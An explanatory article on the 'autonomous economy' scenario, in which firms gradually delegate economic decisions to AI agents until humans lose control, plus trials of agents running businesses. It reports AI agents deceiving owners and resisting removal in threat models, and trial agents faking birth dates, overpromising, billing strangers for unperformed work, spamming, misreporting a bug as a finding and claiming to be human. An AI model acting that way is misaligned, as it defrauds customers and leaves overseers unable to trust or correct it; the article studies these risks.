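# The autonomous economy: how handing economic decisions to AI agents could end in a catastrophic loss of human control

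## What is the autonomous economy scenario, and where does it come from?

The autonomous economy is a scenario from AI safety research in which people lose control of their economy through ordinary business decisions. Firms hand more and more decisions to AI systems because the systems are quicker or cheaper than employees. Eventually AI systems run most production, trade and investment, and people can no longer supervise them or manage without them. Nobody plans this outcome, and it can happen without an attack or coup. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) tells it as a short story titled "Autonomous Economy".

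### Agents, delegation and review

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps and acts through tools such as email, software or a bank account. For example, an agent might keep a warehouse stocked by comparing suppliers, negotiating with them by email and paying the invoices. A chatbot that only answers a question about suppliers is not an agent in this sense.

Delegation means letting an AI agent make a decision that a person used to make. Most of it is harmless and much of it is useful. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a catalogue of AI risks from earlier literature, notes that delegation can save time and money, and lists it as a risk when it is unconstrained or inappropriate. The same entry includes the motive behind the whole scenario, which is that organisations may hand control to AI systems to stay competitive or reduce costs.

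How much control people keep after delegating depends on how they check the agent's work. Effective review can detect a bad decision and change it, while formal approval is only a signature from someone who lacks the time or knowledge to judge. Suppose an agent sends a purchasing manager four hundred orders a day, each with an "approve" button. The manager has full authority over every order but reviews almost none of them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes the same gap in organisations, which may keep legal authority over an AI system and physical access to it but find it hard to intervene because they have no workable alternative to the system.

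An autonomous economy is one in which AI agents make most production, trading, hiring and investment decisions without effective human review, though people may still formally approve them.

### The story of 2023

The scenario begins with AI systems drafting emails and doing other simple jobs. People find that the systems work faster and better than any person could, so they give them more jobs with less supervision.

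Competition then gives companies a reason beyond convenience to hand work to AI. Some automate whole processes or departments, which costs less than paying staff and gives better results, and their rivals follow to stay in business. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that this creates selection pressure, meaning that competition spreads the AI systems that get copied and used most, whatever their other traits. Companies make more copies of the models that perform best, and if a talent for deception or self-preservation helps a model spread, they unintentionally multiply that trait too. Charm also helps systems spread in the scenario, because people form relationships with charming systems, copy them widely and find them harder to remove.

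As AI agents take over more decisions, they increasingly deal with other agents. They evaluate information much faster than people, so business speeds up. Managers who can no longer follow events then have a sensible reason to delegate more of their decisions, which speeds up business further. This cycle continues until the economy is fully autonomous.

Because agents do almost everything better, people now have little reason to learn anything, and they gradually lose the capacity to look after and govern themselves. AI companions provide company without requiring compromise, which weakens people's social skills and ability to cooperate. This loss matters because people would need to cooperate on a large scale to change course.

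By this stage, people depend on the agents too heavily to realistically switch them off. Some also believe that the more intelligent systems deserve rights, which rules out shutting those systems down. Competition among the agents keeps favouring selfish behaviour, and people may not notice because they have given up most of their oversight. In the end, the agents pursue their own goals without regard for human wellbeing, "with catastrophic consequences". The scenario has no dates, and it leaves open what the agents want and how exactly people come to harm.

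Hendrycks and colleagues call a trait "selfish" if it expands the influence of AI systems at people's expense, even if the systems have no malice and no awareness that people exist. An AI system that automates a task and puts many people out of work is selfish by this definition, and so is one that helps to build a company too complicated for anyone but an AI to run. Such a broad definition makes it easy to believe that selfish traits will spread. But the end of the scenario relies on programs that deceive the firms using them, which are very different from a scheduling program that a firm would struggle to replace.

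### The restatement of 2025

Two years later, *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) described the same scenario as part of an argument about national security, calling it "erosion of control". The account begins with firms that refuse to let AI guide their decisions falling behind competitors that do, while managers who try to keep oversight find that commerce moves faster than they can understand. It then describes three further steps.

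In "self-reinforcing dependence", firms need still more AI to keep up with operations that AI already manages. The systems start with emails and administrative tasks, as in 2023, then go on to supervise departments and run supply chains too large for any person to manage.

In the next stage, "irreversible entanglement", society can no longer separate essential infrastructure and markets from AI without risking their collapse, and people have lost the skills to take over again. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang compare this dependence to a country's reliance on its power grid, which it could in principle shut off, but only with immense harm.

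The last step, "cession of authority", concerns the state, whereas the 2023 story was about companies and their customers. A military without AI would be outmatched, so governments must rely on automated defence too. A government that depends on AI for its own security is badly placed to rescue an economy that also depends on it.

The section on erosion of control also leaves out parts of the story. It has no AI companions, no campaign for AI rights and, most importantly, no selfish agents: none of its AIs evolve, deceive their owners or resist removal. It is closer to a different passage of the 2023 paper, in which Hendrycks and colleagues described a "gradual slide into dependence" that ends in enfeeblement, a state in which people have lost their know-how and their understanding of how civilisation works. They compared it to the film *WALL-E*. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) also calls this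 process enfeeblement and stresses that each act of delegation seems rational in isolation.

Dropping the selfish agents makes the scenario easier to believe, because it no longer depends on a contested theory of how AI systems evolve. But in the earlier story, the agents' selfishness was the reason that losing control ended in disaster. The later version ends with AI systems in effective control and people at the margins of their own economic order, without explaining why those systems would treat people badly.

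### Earlier and parallel versions

The idea is older than either paper. Bill Joy's essay *Why the future doesn't need us*, published in *Wired* in 2000, quoted a long passage by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs had killed three people. Joy found the passage in a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil and read it before learning who wrote it. He called Kaczynski's actions criminally insane but saw some merit in the reasoning. Kaczynski expected people to drift into dependence on machines because machines made better decisions, without people deliberately surrendering power or machines seizing it. Eventually, the decisions needed to keep society running would be too complex for humans to make, and turning the machines off "would amount to suicide". Writers on AI safety have continued to quote the passage, and *On Controllability of AI* (2020) does so at length.

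Kaczynski's account already contains most of the scenario, but it leaves out competition. The people in it delegate simply because the results are better, which does not explain why they would carry on after seeing where it led. Joy found that element in the work of the roboticist Hans Moravec, who imagined robot industries competing for matter, energy and space until biological humans could no longer afford to live. Moravec thought governments could delay this, perhaps for a long while, by taxing the robots' output.

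Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) belongs to this line of thought only loosely. According to the reading-group summary *Superintelligence 18*, Bostrom worried that the artificial minds that earn wages most effectively might not be conscious. If such minds replaced people, Earth could have an advanced civilisation with nobody there to benefit from it. The autonomous economy scenario is about who directs the economy rather than who is left to benefit from it, and it could happen even if every human remained alive and conscious.

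The closest precursor to this scenario is *Ascended Economy?*, a blog post by the psychiatrist Scott Alexander (2016). Alexander imagined a battery company that replaces its inventor, its workers and its chief executive with software and robots, each time for sound commercial reasons. He then imagined the same happening across the economy, so that algorithm-run banks lend to algorithm-run companies that make goods for other algorithm-run companies. He acknowledged that companies come into being to serve human demand, so an economy that served nobody would have to arise by accident. He did not expect this future, because he thought superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, would arrive suddenly in a laboratory before anyone could build an economy around it. If AI progressed more slowly than that, he thought the world would end up with something like the ascended economy.

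*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) describes the slower case in two parts, rejecting the usual picture of a malicious AI system that surprises its creators. In the first part, AI systems get better at pursuing proxies, which are measurable stand-ins, such as profit, for what people want. Human reasoning cannot compete, and people slowly lose the ability to steer society. In the second, training produces some systems that seek influence, because such systems have good reason to perform well in training. They behave usefully until a crisis, then fail together, and people cannot recover. The second part closely resembles the 2023 account of selfish agents, while the first, much like the 2025 version, does not depend on such agents.

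Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, credited Alexander with the term "ascended economy" and described a "production web" of automated companies that trade with one another and need no one outside the web. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) drew on both Alexander and Christiano in *Gradual Disempowerment*. Gradual disempowerment is a slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human participation. Kulveit and colleagues argue that these institutions have served people largely because they could not run without human participation. The autonomous economy is the economic part of this process.

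### Neighbouring scenarios

In the usual version of a sudden AI takeover, as Kulveit and colleagues summarise it, AI systems with the wrong goals act abruptly to gain a decisive advantage, possibly after a period of deceiving their makers. The autonomous economy scenario doesn't require such an abrupt start, though it may end in a similar way. In the comments under Christiano's post, the researcher Carl Shulman complained that readers were concluding that no robot armies would ever seize control. Christiano conceded that a robot takeover would follow, perhaps about a year after things went wrong. He had written about the earlier period because he thought it held the last chances to avoid disaster. Shulman also doubted that this in-between state could last. He thought people whose AI systems were fairly well aligned would use them to repair the damage, and people who had lost the power to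 do so would soon lose nearly everything. Christiano himself thought people would most likely avoid catastrophe by solving intent alignment, that is, by building AI systems that try to do what their users or owners want.

An autonomous economy is defined by who makes the decisions rather than who does the work and earns the income, so it is distinct from mass unemployment, though the two would probably arrive together. A factory could replace all its workers with robots while its managers still choose what to build, or it could keep every worker and let an AI agent give the orders. Hendrycks and colleagues noted in 2023 that a society could provide for all its unemployed and still end up completely reliant on AI.

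In an autonomous economy, owners and executives lose control along with everybody else. This differs from a seizure of power by a few people, which the passage that Joy quoted treats as the alternative case, in which humans keep control of the machines but only "a tiny elite" holds it. Such a seizure could still lead to an autonomous economy, since a small group that ran everything through AI agents might later find that it could not review their decisions either.

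### The claims on which the scenario depends

The scenario is a chain, and people could avoid the outcome by breaking it at any link. Four claims all have to be true.

1. Delegation continues. Firms keep handing decisions to AI agents after effective review has stopped being possible, even though some of the people involved can see the danger.
2. The harm escapes notice. It does not have to stay hidden for ever, only until it is too late to act on the discovery.
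3. Reversal becomes impossible, in the sense that people have no realistic means of undoing the change even if they want to. A legal right to switch the agents off would not refute this claim. The test in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* is whether delegation stays reversible in practice, and independent fallback systems, retained human expertise and tested plans for a transition all make it more so.
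4. The result is catastrophic. People might lose control of an economy that went on feeding, housing and entertaining them. Some would call that a catastrophe in itself, and others would want to know what actually goes wrong.

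## What would an economy run mostly by AI agents look like?

Delegation, the subject of the first claim, comes in degrees. A clothing company can ask an AI agent to suggest a fabric supplier, or it can let the same agent choose the supplier and pay the bill. Five levels cover the range, from the least authority to the most:

1. The agent advises. It compares suppliers, and a human buyer chooses one and places the order.
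2. The agent acts after approval. It prepares the order, and the buyer has to confirm it.
3. The agent acts and a person reviews its work afterwards. It places orders all week, and the buyer checks them on Friday.
4. The agent acts without review. It orders what the company needs within a budget, and nobody looks at single orders unless something visibly goes wrong.
5. The agent directs other agents and allocates capital. It decides which products to make, divides the budget among the agents that buy, sell and advertise, and replaces the ones that do badly.

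These levels describe an agent's authority, not its ability. *Ten Principles of AI Agent Economics* (Yang and Zhai, 2025) makes the same distinction between autonomy as a capability and autonomy as a right to allocate resources and carry out decisions. A crude program that reorders stock can be at level 4, while a brilliant model whose owner only asks it for advice is at level 1.

Shoppers can already choose between levels. According to *Mastercard and Visa want AI bots at checkout* (Sataua, 2026), Meta's shopping agent Muse finds products and goes through the checkout but leaves final approval to the user, which is level 2. In September 2026 Mastercard introduced a virtual card that lets an agent buy online without asking before each purchase. Cardholders can cap spending, restrict shops or require approval, so the same card can work at level 2 or level 4. Few people seem ready for level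 4. In a survey of British and American fashion shoppers for the payments company ACI Worldwide, only 7% said they would let an AI assistant buy without approval, even under conditions fixed in advance.

### Why the last two levels matter most

At the first three levels, a person looks at each decision or its result and may still be able to change it. This only helps if the review is effective. The purchasing manager who approves four hundred orders a day without reading them is formally at level 2 but in practice at level 4. At level 3, the review can also come too late to undo a mistake. A buyer who finds one on Friday can cancel next week's order but can't restore fabric that has already been cut.

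In an autonomous economy, most decisions happen at levels 4 and 5. At level 4, people set an agent's limits, such as its budget, but don't control what it does within them. At level 5, agents also set the limits for other agents.

The share of jobs that firms have automated is a poor measure of how much of the economy AI agents run. It leaves out workers who keep their jobs but take orders from an agent, as well as decisions that were never part of anyone's job. For example, an agent can reconsider the price of every coat in a shop once a minute, which no shop ever employed a person to do.

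Counting decisions can also mislead, because most of them are tiny. Splunk's *The Agent Economy*, a software vendor's blog post, reports that x402, a system through which programs pay each other for online services, handled about 75 million payments in thirty days, worth only $24 million altogether. One decision to build a factory could easily matter more than all of those payments combined, so a sensible measure would weight decisions by how much money they move or how many people they affect.

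Nobody can yet calculate such a figure for the world economy. In *The Agentic Economy*, Gondauri and Batiashvili (2026) note that a firm may use AI tools without delegating any meaningful economic decisions to them, and that there are no comparable global data on delegated tasks and human overrides.

### How agents would make and sell a coat

Suppose a company brings out a winter coat in an economy where most firms work at levels 4 and 5.

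The company's design agent buys weather and fashion forecasts from other agents, generates several hundred designs and chooses a dark green coat with recycled filling. An employee could veto the design, but she would find it much harder to judge whether it was the best of several hundred, or to check forecasts she cannot reproduce.

A purchasing agent then sends the specification to forty textile mills, whose own agents bid for the work. Within seconds it splits the order among three mills. A manager could read the contracts afterwards and exclude a mill from the next round. But to find out why one mill bid so low, she would probably have to visit it, because the mill's agent wrote all the documents she can read.

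Most customers shop through a personal AI assistant, so the pricing agent bargains with each assistant separately. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) think that such bargaining could become extremely fast and frequent. They cite early evidence that more capable assistants get better deals for their users. Each customer sees her own price and can refuse it, but doesn't know what others paid. The company's managers could set a minimum price.

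Companies now have to advertise to the assistant instead of the customer. The company's advertising agent bids for a place on the assistant's shortlist. The customer sees three coats and can ask for more, but doesn't see the auction that selected those three.

The freight agent books space on a ship, then sells it to the agent for a more urgent cargo and takes a later sailing. Tomašev and colleagues describe a similar bargain between two assistants that want the same holiday accommodation. One lets the other have it in return for compensation, which it can spend on its user's other requests. A logistics manager could track the coats on a map and pay to move them back to the earlier ship, but she would not know whose goods she had displaced.

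Another firm's agent uses the freight agent's data to write an insurance policy for that one voyage, and pays automatically if the container arrives wet. The insurer's staff could cap the total risk they accept on a shipping route, but they could not examine each policy because thousands start and expire every hour.

A lender's agent finances the fabric with a seventy-day loan and bases the interest rate on the pricing agent's sales forecast. This is a level 5 decision, because money lent for coats can't be lent to another business. A bank official could look up the loan and refuse to renew it, but would have trouble judging whether the other business deserved the money more.

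Now suppose the company's chief executive dislikes the coat and cancels it. She has every right to, but the mills have already cut the fabric, the freight agent has paid for the ship, and the lender's agent has relied on the expected sales. Agents at other firms have made commitments that depend on these, and she has no list of them. The company could afford to cancel one coat, but she could not predict the cost of cancelling the whole winter collection.

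### The production web

The customer in this example still gets a good coat. Customers also do well for a long time in the "production web" story from Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*.

The story starts with software that analyses a company's cash flow, work and internal communications and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers discover that it can also direct their staff and even settle staff conflicts. It spreads through nearly every industry, sometimes replacing chief executives, and companies that don't use it fall behind.

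The most automated companies negotiate fastest, so they increasingly trade with one another. They include suppliers of materials, builders, utilities and manufacturers whose robots can make almost anything. Together they form the production web, a group that has everything it needs to keep producing. One member develops engineering software that can improve the management software. Within a few years, software and robots replace the human workers at most of these companies, and the workers leave with generous retirement packages.

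Waiting for banks now slows the companies down, so they switch to purely digital currencies. Regulators who want to know how the companies produce so much so cheaply find no paper trail to audit.

People lose control of the companies' goals at about the same time. Each company loosely aims to maximise production in its industry, but its real objective is hidden in a huge set of numerical parameters, which developers tuned in the software's early days to produce profitable behaviour. The difference between the two is barely noticeable while the companies depend on human customers. Even worried board members can't tell whether the companies are serving people or merely appeasing them. Lawyers can't show that anyone has suffered, because the usual test in competition law is whether consumers are worse off, and consumers are getting very good deals.

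Eventually people agree that the companies' objectives are incompatible with human survival. By then the factories are well defended and people rely on them for basic needs. The companies no longer have to please anyone, and they gradually use up resources that people need but machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

Critch tells several versions of the story to show how little the details matter. In one, firms automate engineering before management. In another, the banks automate too, and regulators demand reports on how each company's spending benefits society. Some countries relax these rules to attract production web companies, and their economies boom, so stricter countries have to follow or decline. A much faster version begins with automated organisations that broker deals in a new digital currency, and the change reaches most major companies in about five months.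 All the versions end the same way because competition to produce more has the same effect whichever job or institution changes first.

The weak point in this scenario is the change in the companies' purpose. Automated companies could trade at full speed in such a web while their agents faithfully pursued shareholders' interests, and the profits would go to whatever the shareholders wanted. Automation and trade between machines are therefore not enough to produce the bad ending. The agents' objectives would also have to differ from what the owners intended, and the owners would have to fail to correct them while they still could.

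### Designed or accidental, open or sealed

Tomašev and colleagues, who all work at Google DeepMind, offer a way of comparing such economies. They ask whether people designed the agent economy or it simply emerged as firms adopted agents. They also ask how "permeable" it is, meaning how far events inside it affect the human economy and the other way round. The two questions give four types:

| | Open to the human economy | Largely sealed off |
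|---|---|---|
| **Emerges by accident** | Agents take part in the existing economy, as in the coat example | Some separation arises by itself, for instance because people and agents find it hard to trade |
| **Designed** | People build special markets for agents and control their links to ordinary ones | Agents trade in a closed environment for safe experiments |

Tomašev and colleagues expect an accidental and open agent economy unless people change course. They worry that trouble among agents would spread to everyone else. They compare this risk to the "flash crash" of 2010, in which automated trading is thought to have set off a sudden collapse in share prices.

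Sealing the agent economy off completely would make it useless, since its products could never reach anyone. Tomašev and colleagues suggest partial barriers instead, such as a special currency for agents, with some human oversight wherever agents exchange it for ordinary money. A single firm can't create such a barrier, because the economy's openness depends on what everyone does. If one coat company kept its agents out of the open market, its rivals' agents would keep trading there.

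The production web doesn't fit neatly into the table, because it goes on using people's land and water even as they find it harder and harder to affect what happens inside it. A useful barrier would contain the damage while still letting people step in. A separate currency could therefore help or harm, depending on whether people can still inspect the payments and stop them.

### How agents could pay, sign and own

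Agents can already spend money, but it belongs to someone else. Xu (2026) points out in *The Agent Economy* that today's agents can't own assets, enter binding agreements or receive payments directly. A person always holds the legal identity, bank account or cryptographic keys they rely on. Even a shell company doesn't remove this dependence, since it still has human directors or beneficiaries.

Payment systems work within this limit by recording what a person has authorised. Google's *Agent Payments Protocol (AP2)* uses two digitally signed "mandates", one for the purchase and one for the payment, and each has an open and a closed stage. An open mandate sets limits in advance, such as "a green coat in medium for under £150", so the agent can complete the purchase while the user is away. A closed mandate authorises one specific purchase and its exact amount. The signatures leave a record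 for settling disputes. Mastercard has a similar record, but Sataua reported that when *Fortune* asked who would be responsible if an agent bought something outside its instructions, the company did not specify.

Payments between agents have started too. Mastercard (2026) launched a service for them in June, with support from more than thirty companies, including Stripe and Coinbase. PYMNTS's *Mastercard Enables AI Agents to Pay Each Other* describes it as a system for frequent small payments by card, stablecoin (a digital currency tied to an ordinary one) or other means. Mastercard's *Agent Pay for Machines* gives a modest example in which a coffee shop tells an agent to build and launch its web pages.

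The rules for this are still unsettled. The FIDO Alliance (2026), an industry body that sets standards for secure login, announced in April that it would develop common standards for agents, starting from work by Google and Mastercard. Some firms have also pulled back. AAIF's *How Does Agentic Commerce Work* reports that OpenAI first built its shopping protocol around buying inside ChatGPT, then narrowed it in March 2026 to finding products, leaving merchants to run their own checkouts.

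Xu's proposal would go much further by giving agents their own wallets on a blockchain, a shared ledger that no single institution runs. Suppose one agent hires another to do a calculation. It deposits the fee in a "smart contract", a program on the ledger that holds the money. The second agent submits a proof that it has done the work, and the program checks the proof and releases the fee. Neither agent needs a bank or a court. An agent could use its earnings to buy the computing power and electricity it runs on, and so keep running without a human to pay for it.

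*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) instead proposes a legal form called the "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, which people would own and AI systems would run. Like an ordinary company, it could hold property, make contracts, sue and be sued. The main purpose is to make agents identifiable, so that someone harmed by one can trace it to a company and its owners.

An A-corp would act through digital keys. Its owner would give a master key to an AI manager, which could then spend the company's money, sign its contracts and settle its lawsuits. The manager could issue weaker keys to other agents, allowing one to read the accounts, for example, and another to spend up to $100. A bank or supplier would check each key against a public register before doing business.

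That register does not exist, and ordinary company law can also be an obstacle. Delaware, for example, requires company directors to be human. Arbel and colleagues point out that the key technology is already in wide use, so the obstacles are mostly legal. They also expect the surviving A-corps to pursue goals that generally match those of their senior AI managers. This would make an A-corp easier to identify and punish, but it would not guarantee that the company does what its owners want.

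In an A-corp, people still own the capital. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) considers what would happen if AI systems owned some of it. The paper assumes that AI can do every economically valuable task better than people. AI systems might keep the income from their services because managers seeking profit had given them the authority to do so, or because they had taken that authority. They could act as legal persons, on behalf of a parent company, through human "puppets" or outside the law.

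If AI systems respected human property, the result would be a "dual economy" in which people and AI systems both build up capital. Growiec and colleagues expect the AI-owned share of physical capital to rise towards 100%, which would leave people with a shrinking share of the pre-tax income that capital earns.

People could lose their share in this way without becoming poorer. As an invented example, suppose people own 99% of all capital and theirs grows by 2% a year, while AI-owned capital grows by 10%. After 61 years, human wealth has more than tripled, but AI systems own half of everything. After another 61 years, AI systems own 99%. Growiec and colleagues add that the two economies might come into conflict over land, energy or minerals, and that AI systems might then stop respecting human property. The dual economy is a theoretical scenario, but a legislature could create an A-corp.

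### What people would still do

Some people would live on their investments. They would receive dividends and could sell their shares or vote for a new board, though the new board would also need agents. Most people own too few shares to get much income or influence from them. Growiec and colleagues cite an estimate that the Gini coefficient for US share ownership is above 0.9, where 0 means everyone owns the same amount and 1 means one person owns everything.

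Everyone would still be a consumer. People could refuse a coat or ask their assistants for a different one, and companies would respond as long as they needed customers. In the fastest version of Critch's story, automated organisations build free houses, and within a year they are building fast enough to house around a billion people during their children's lifetimes. They also give existing homeowners cars and yachts so that those whose houses have lost value don't press for regulation.

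Directors and officials would still sign documents, because the law requires a human signature or because other people find one reassuring. Gondauri and Batiashvili use the term "human sovereignty" for an arrangement in which machines may do much of the work, but people set the goals, interpret the exceptions and can overrule any decision. A director who signs whatever the agents have prepared gives little more than formal approval.

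Growiec and colleagues suggest that physical work may take longer to automate than mental work, and that a shortage of machines for AI to operate could benefit manual workers for a while. The people who sew and unload the coat could then keep their jobs after the designer, the buyer and the loan officer had lost theirs. The carpenters in Critch's story also do well at first. The free housing project hires about 100,000 of them, and ten carpenters with robots can build a house in six hours. Robots then start to replace the carpenters, and by the end of the first year the project is building ten times as many houses a day.

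## How much economic decision-making have AI agents taken over so far?

As of December 2026, AI agents do a lot of work for people but make few large economic decisions on their own. Some of the evidence comes from trials in which researchers gave agents whole businesses to run. These trials test how well agents cope with the most authority. Surveys and payment records give a rougher idea of how much authority firms and shoppers have actually handed over.

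### Starting a business from nothing

Andon Labs, a company that evaluates the safety of AI systems, published the most ambitious of these trials on 5 December. In Make Me a Million-Bench (MMM-Bench), three leading models each had to think of five businesses and run them with real money and customers. According to *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026), each business had $1,000, a US bank account, a debit card, a way to take card payments, a website, a browser and email. The agents could create other agents to help them. They were not allowed to send unsolicited messages to strangers, and they had to offer easy refunds and deliver within 24 hours. They could only sell things that a customer couldn't get by asking a chatbot.

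The businesses opened on 30 November and ran for 77 hours. The individual results in Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* show that all fifteen lost money.

| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business | Range of losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 | $18 to $254 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $203 | $95 to $503 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 | $130 to $311 |

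Astra came first because it did the least. Andon Labs said it had calculated that "doing nothing was the most profitable strategy". It spent only $65 per business on advertising and applied the 24-hour rule so strictly that it turned away paying customers.

Fable's results are a better guide to what agents can do. Its most successful ideas were energy-code reports for builders who need permits, which brought in $316, and same-day printed programmes for funerals, which brought in $338 from two sales. The funeral business still made the largest loss of all fifteen businesses, because Fable spent over $800 to get those sales.

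All twelve sales in the trial came through Google adverts, so revenue depended heavily on how many people bought something after clicking. Only 1.7% of Fable's visitors did, compared with about 4% for a typical business run by people. Fable's five businesses earned $698 and lost $1,013, so they must have spent about $1,700. As a rough estimate, if 4% of the same visitors had bought something, the businesses would have earned about $1,640 and almost broken even. This ignores the cost of fulfilling the extra orders, but it lends credibility to Andon Labs' conclusion that the models can't yet run a profitable business alone but are getting close.

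Seventy-seven hours is also a very short time, and most human founders would probably lose money in their first few days too. A business that opens in the week after Thanksgiving may not be typical.

The agents did not work entirely alone, either. Faisal writes that the rules allowed no human help, but that Astra asked for it 21 times and Neon completed tasks that the other models passed to a person. Neon was the most independent of the three and the least scrupulous. It twice entered an invented date of birth on a sign-up form, which Fable refused to do. It also promised customers things it did not have, but it did not benefit from such behaviour in this trial.

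Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes a similar trial with a much looser brief. Seven models each got $300, an unlocked computer and an instruction to make as much money as possible. After 72 hours they had earned nothing. Email providers blocked Qwen 3.8 for sending too many messages, so it switched to invoices, billing strangers more than $12,000 for work it had never done. The experimenters cancelled all the invoices. Grok 4.5 collected about 780 email addresses of job seekers from an online forum and sent them spam. Almost every agent chose to stay idle for most of the trial, and one paused for more than 40 hours straight.

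Those seven agents used about $2,800 of computing, or $400 each, while spending only $360 on real transactions. Andon Labs did not publish the computing costs of MMM-Bench, but similar costs would have exceeded the average loss of any of the three models.

### Running a business that already exists

Agents do much better when somebody else has already chosen the business. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model manages a simulated vending machine for a year. It starts with $500 and pays $2 a day for the site. It must find suppliers, negotiate with them by email, keep the machine stocked and set prices. Some suppliers try to cheat it, deliveries can arrive late and unhappy customers demand refunds. The score is the bank balance at the end of the year, averaged over five runs.

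In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led with $15,515, followed by Claude Opus 5 with $11,182. The model in tenth place finished with $7,343, more than fourteen times what it started with. The best models worked steadily all year and got good prices by negotiating hard or looking for another supplier.

The models still earn far less than they could. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, cites an Andon Labs estimate that a strong human strategy would earn about $63,000 in the year, four times as much as Astra. The top score has been rising by about $822 a month. At that rate, models would need almost five more years to reach $63,000, though a straight line is a crude forecast. Astra's lead over the second-placed model equals five months of progress at the same rate.

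Real customers are harder to deal with than simulated ones. In a 2025 experiment called Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs let the model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop was a fridge with baskets on top and an iPad for payment. The agent decided what to sell, when to reorder and how much to charge, while people from Andon Labs did the physical work.

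The agent found suppliers for unusual products quickly, but it ran the shop badly. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, the agent only promised to remember the request. It told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist. After an employee asked for a tungsten cube as a joke, metal cubes became a craze, and the agent sold them at a loss. It offered a 25% discount to Anthropic employees, who made up nearly all its customers. When one pointed this out, the agent announced that it would stop giving discounts, but it started again within days.

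Anthropic suspected that training the model to be a helpful assistant had made it too quick to agree with customers, and thought that better instructions and tools would solve much of the problem. The company could not explain why the agent had also claimed to be a person and offered to deliver orders in a blue blazer. It warned that if many businesses relied on similar models, those models might all go wrong for the same reason.

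Andon Labs later helped to set up another vending machine run by an AI agent. According to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), reporters from the *Wall Street Journal* talked the agent into giving away everything it had, and it went bankrupt. Buyers who want a better deal have the same motive, so an agent that people can talk into giving away its stock is unsuited to running a shop without supervision.

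Andon Labs has since moved on to larger premises, with mixed results. The same Slashdot page summarises a reporter's September visit to its AI-run shop in San Francisco, which had no customers, sold nothing useful and was losing money fast. The company also leased a café in Stockholm and gave an agent called Mona the budget and full authority over operations. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) gave a much more favourable account of the café after its first two weeks. But two busy weeks don't show that the café is profitable, and some customers probably came because an AI was in charge.

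### Why finding customers is the hard part

In Vending-Bench 2, an AI agent runs a simulated vending machine business for a year, with most of the problems already solved. The instructions specify the type of business, the machine's location and how Andon Labs will measure success. Simulated customers come every day, and how much they buy depends on the price, the weather and the time of year. The agent can change a price and see the effect the next day, so it gets hundreds of chances to improve over the year.

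The agents in MMM-Bench started with no customers. They had to guess what people wanted, persuade strangers to trust a website that was a day or two old, and pay for every visitor. Ten of the fifteen businesses never made a sale, so their agents had very little to learn from and couldn't tell whether the product, the price or the advert was the problem.

Another trial suggests that finding users is a bigger obstacle than building the product. In Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business*, the agent took over a working iPhone app with 61 users and had $350 and 24 hours to grow the business. It made some good changes to the code, but spent most of the day looking for a way to reach new users. It ended with 66 users, no new revenue and $99.50 less in cash. This was only one agent on one day, but it had the same trouble reaching users as the agents in the other trials.

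Better models may not solve this completely. If one person can use a model to think of a business and build it in an afternoon, so can anyone else who uses that model, and competition will soon reduce the profits. A new company needs an advantage that its rivals can't copy, such as a reputation or a good location.

Established companies already have these things, so they could hand their purchasing or pricing to agents long before any agent could build a successful company from nothing. The autonomous economy scenario mostly involves existing firms delegating one decision after another, so the losses in MMM-Bench are only weak evidence against it. Anthropic similarly argued after Project Vend that an agent doesn't have to be perfect for firms to adopt it, as long as it can compete with people at a lower cost.

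### Is their work good enough to use unchecked?

Epoch AI has tested AI models on the kinds of tasks its own staff do. In the first round, six models attempted 11 tasks, including designing graphics, writing short research reports and planning experiments (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Each model had its own workspace, about as much background information as a new employee, and one attempt at each task with no human help.

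*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported in October that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65%, meaning that their work met 65% of the requirements Epoch would apply to an employee. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely automate the task. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested those two newer models and four others, and none met the standard.

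A score of 65% doesn't mean that agents can take over 65% of the work, because every one of those tasks would have gone back for revision if an employee had submitted it. Somebody still has to find the mistakes, and some are hard to spot. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length too low for the models it was testing, and 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. A manager who read only the conclusion could easily have approved the work.

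Hong and colleagues expect people to hand over each task once models can meet the full standard for it. This has already happened with basic charts. Fable 5.1 could usually make an acceptable one at the first attempt, so they removed the task from the test, and Epoch now partly automates it. If other firms do the same, delegation will come in jumps. An agent could improve for years while a person still checked everything it did, then lose that supervision soon after it met the standard.

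Agents have progressed faster on freelance work, though from a lower base. The Remote Labor Index gives them real projects that clients once paid professionals to do, such as architectural drawings and animations, and human judges compare the results with the professionals' work. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 did at least as well as the professional on 15.8% of projects, up from 2.5% for the best agent when the index began. But these projects come with a clear brief. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, point out that even high scores on such self-contained tasks would not mean AI could do a whole job, which includes working out what the client needs.

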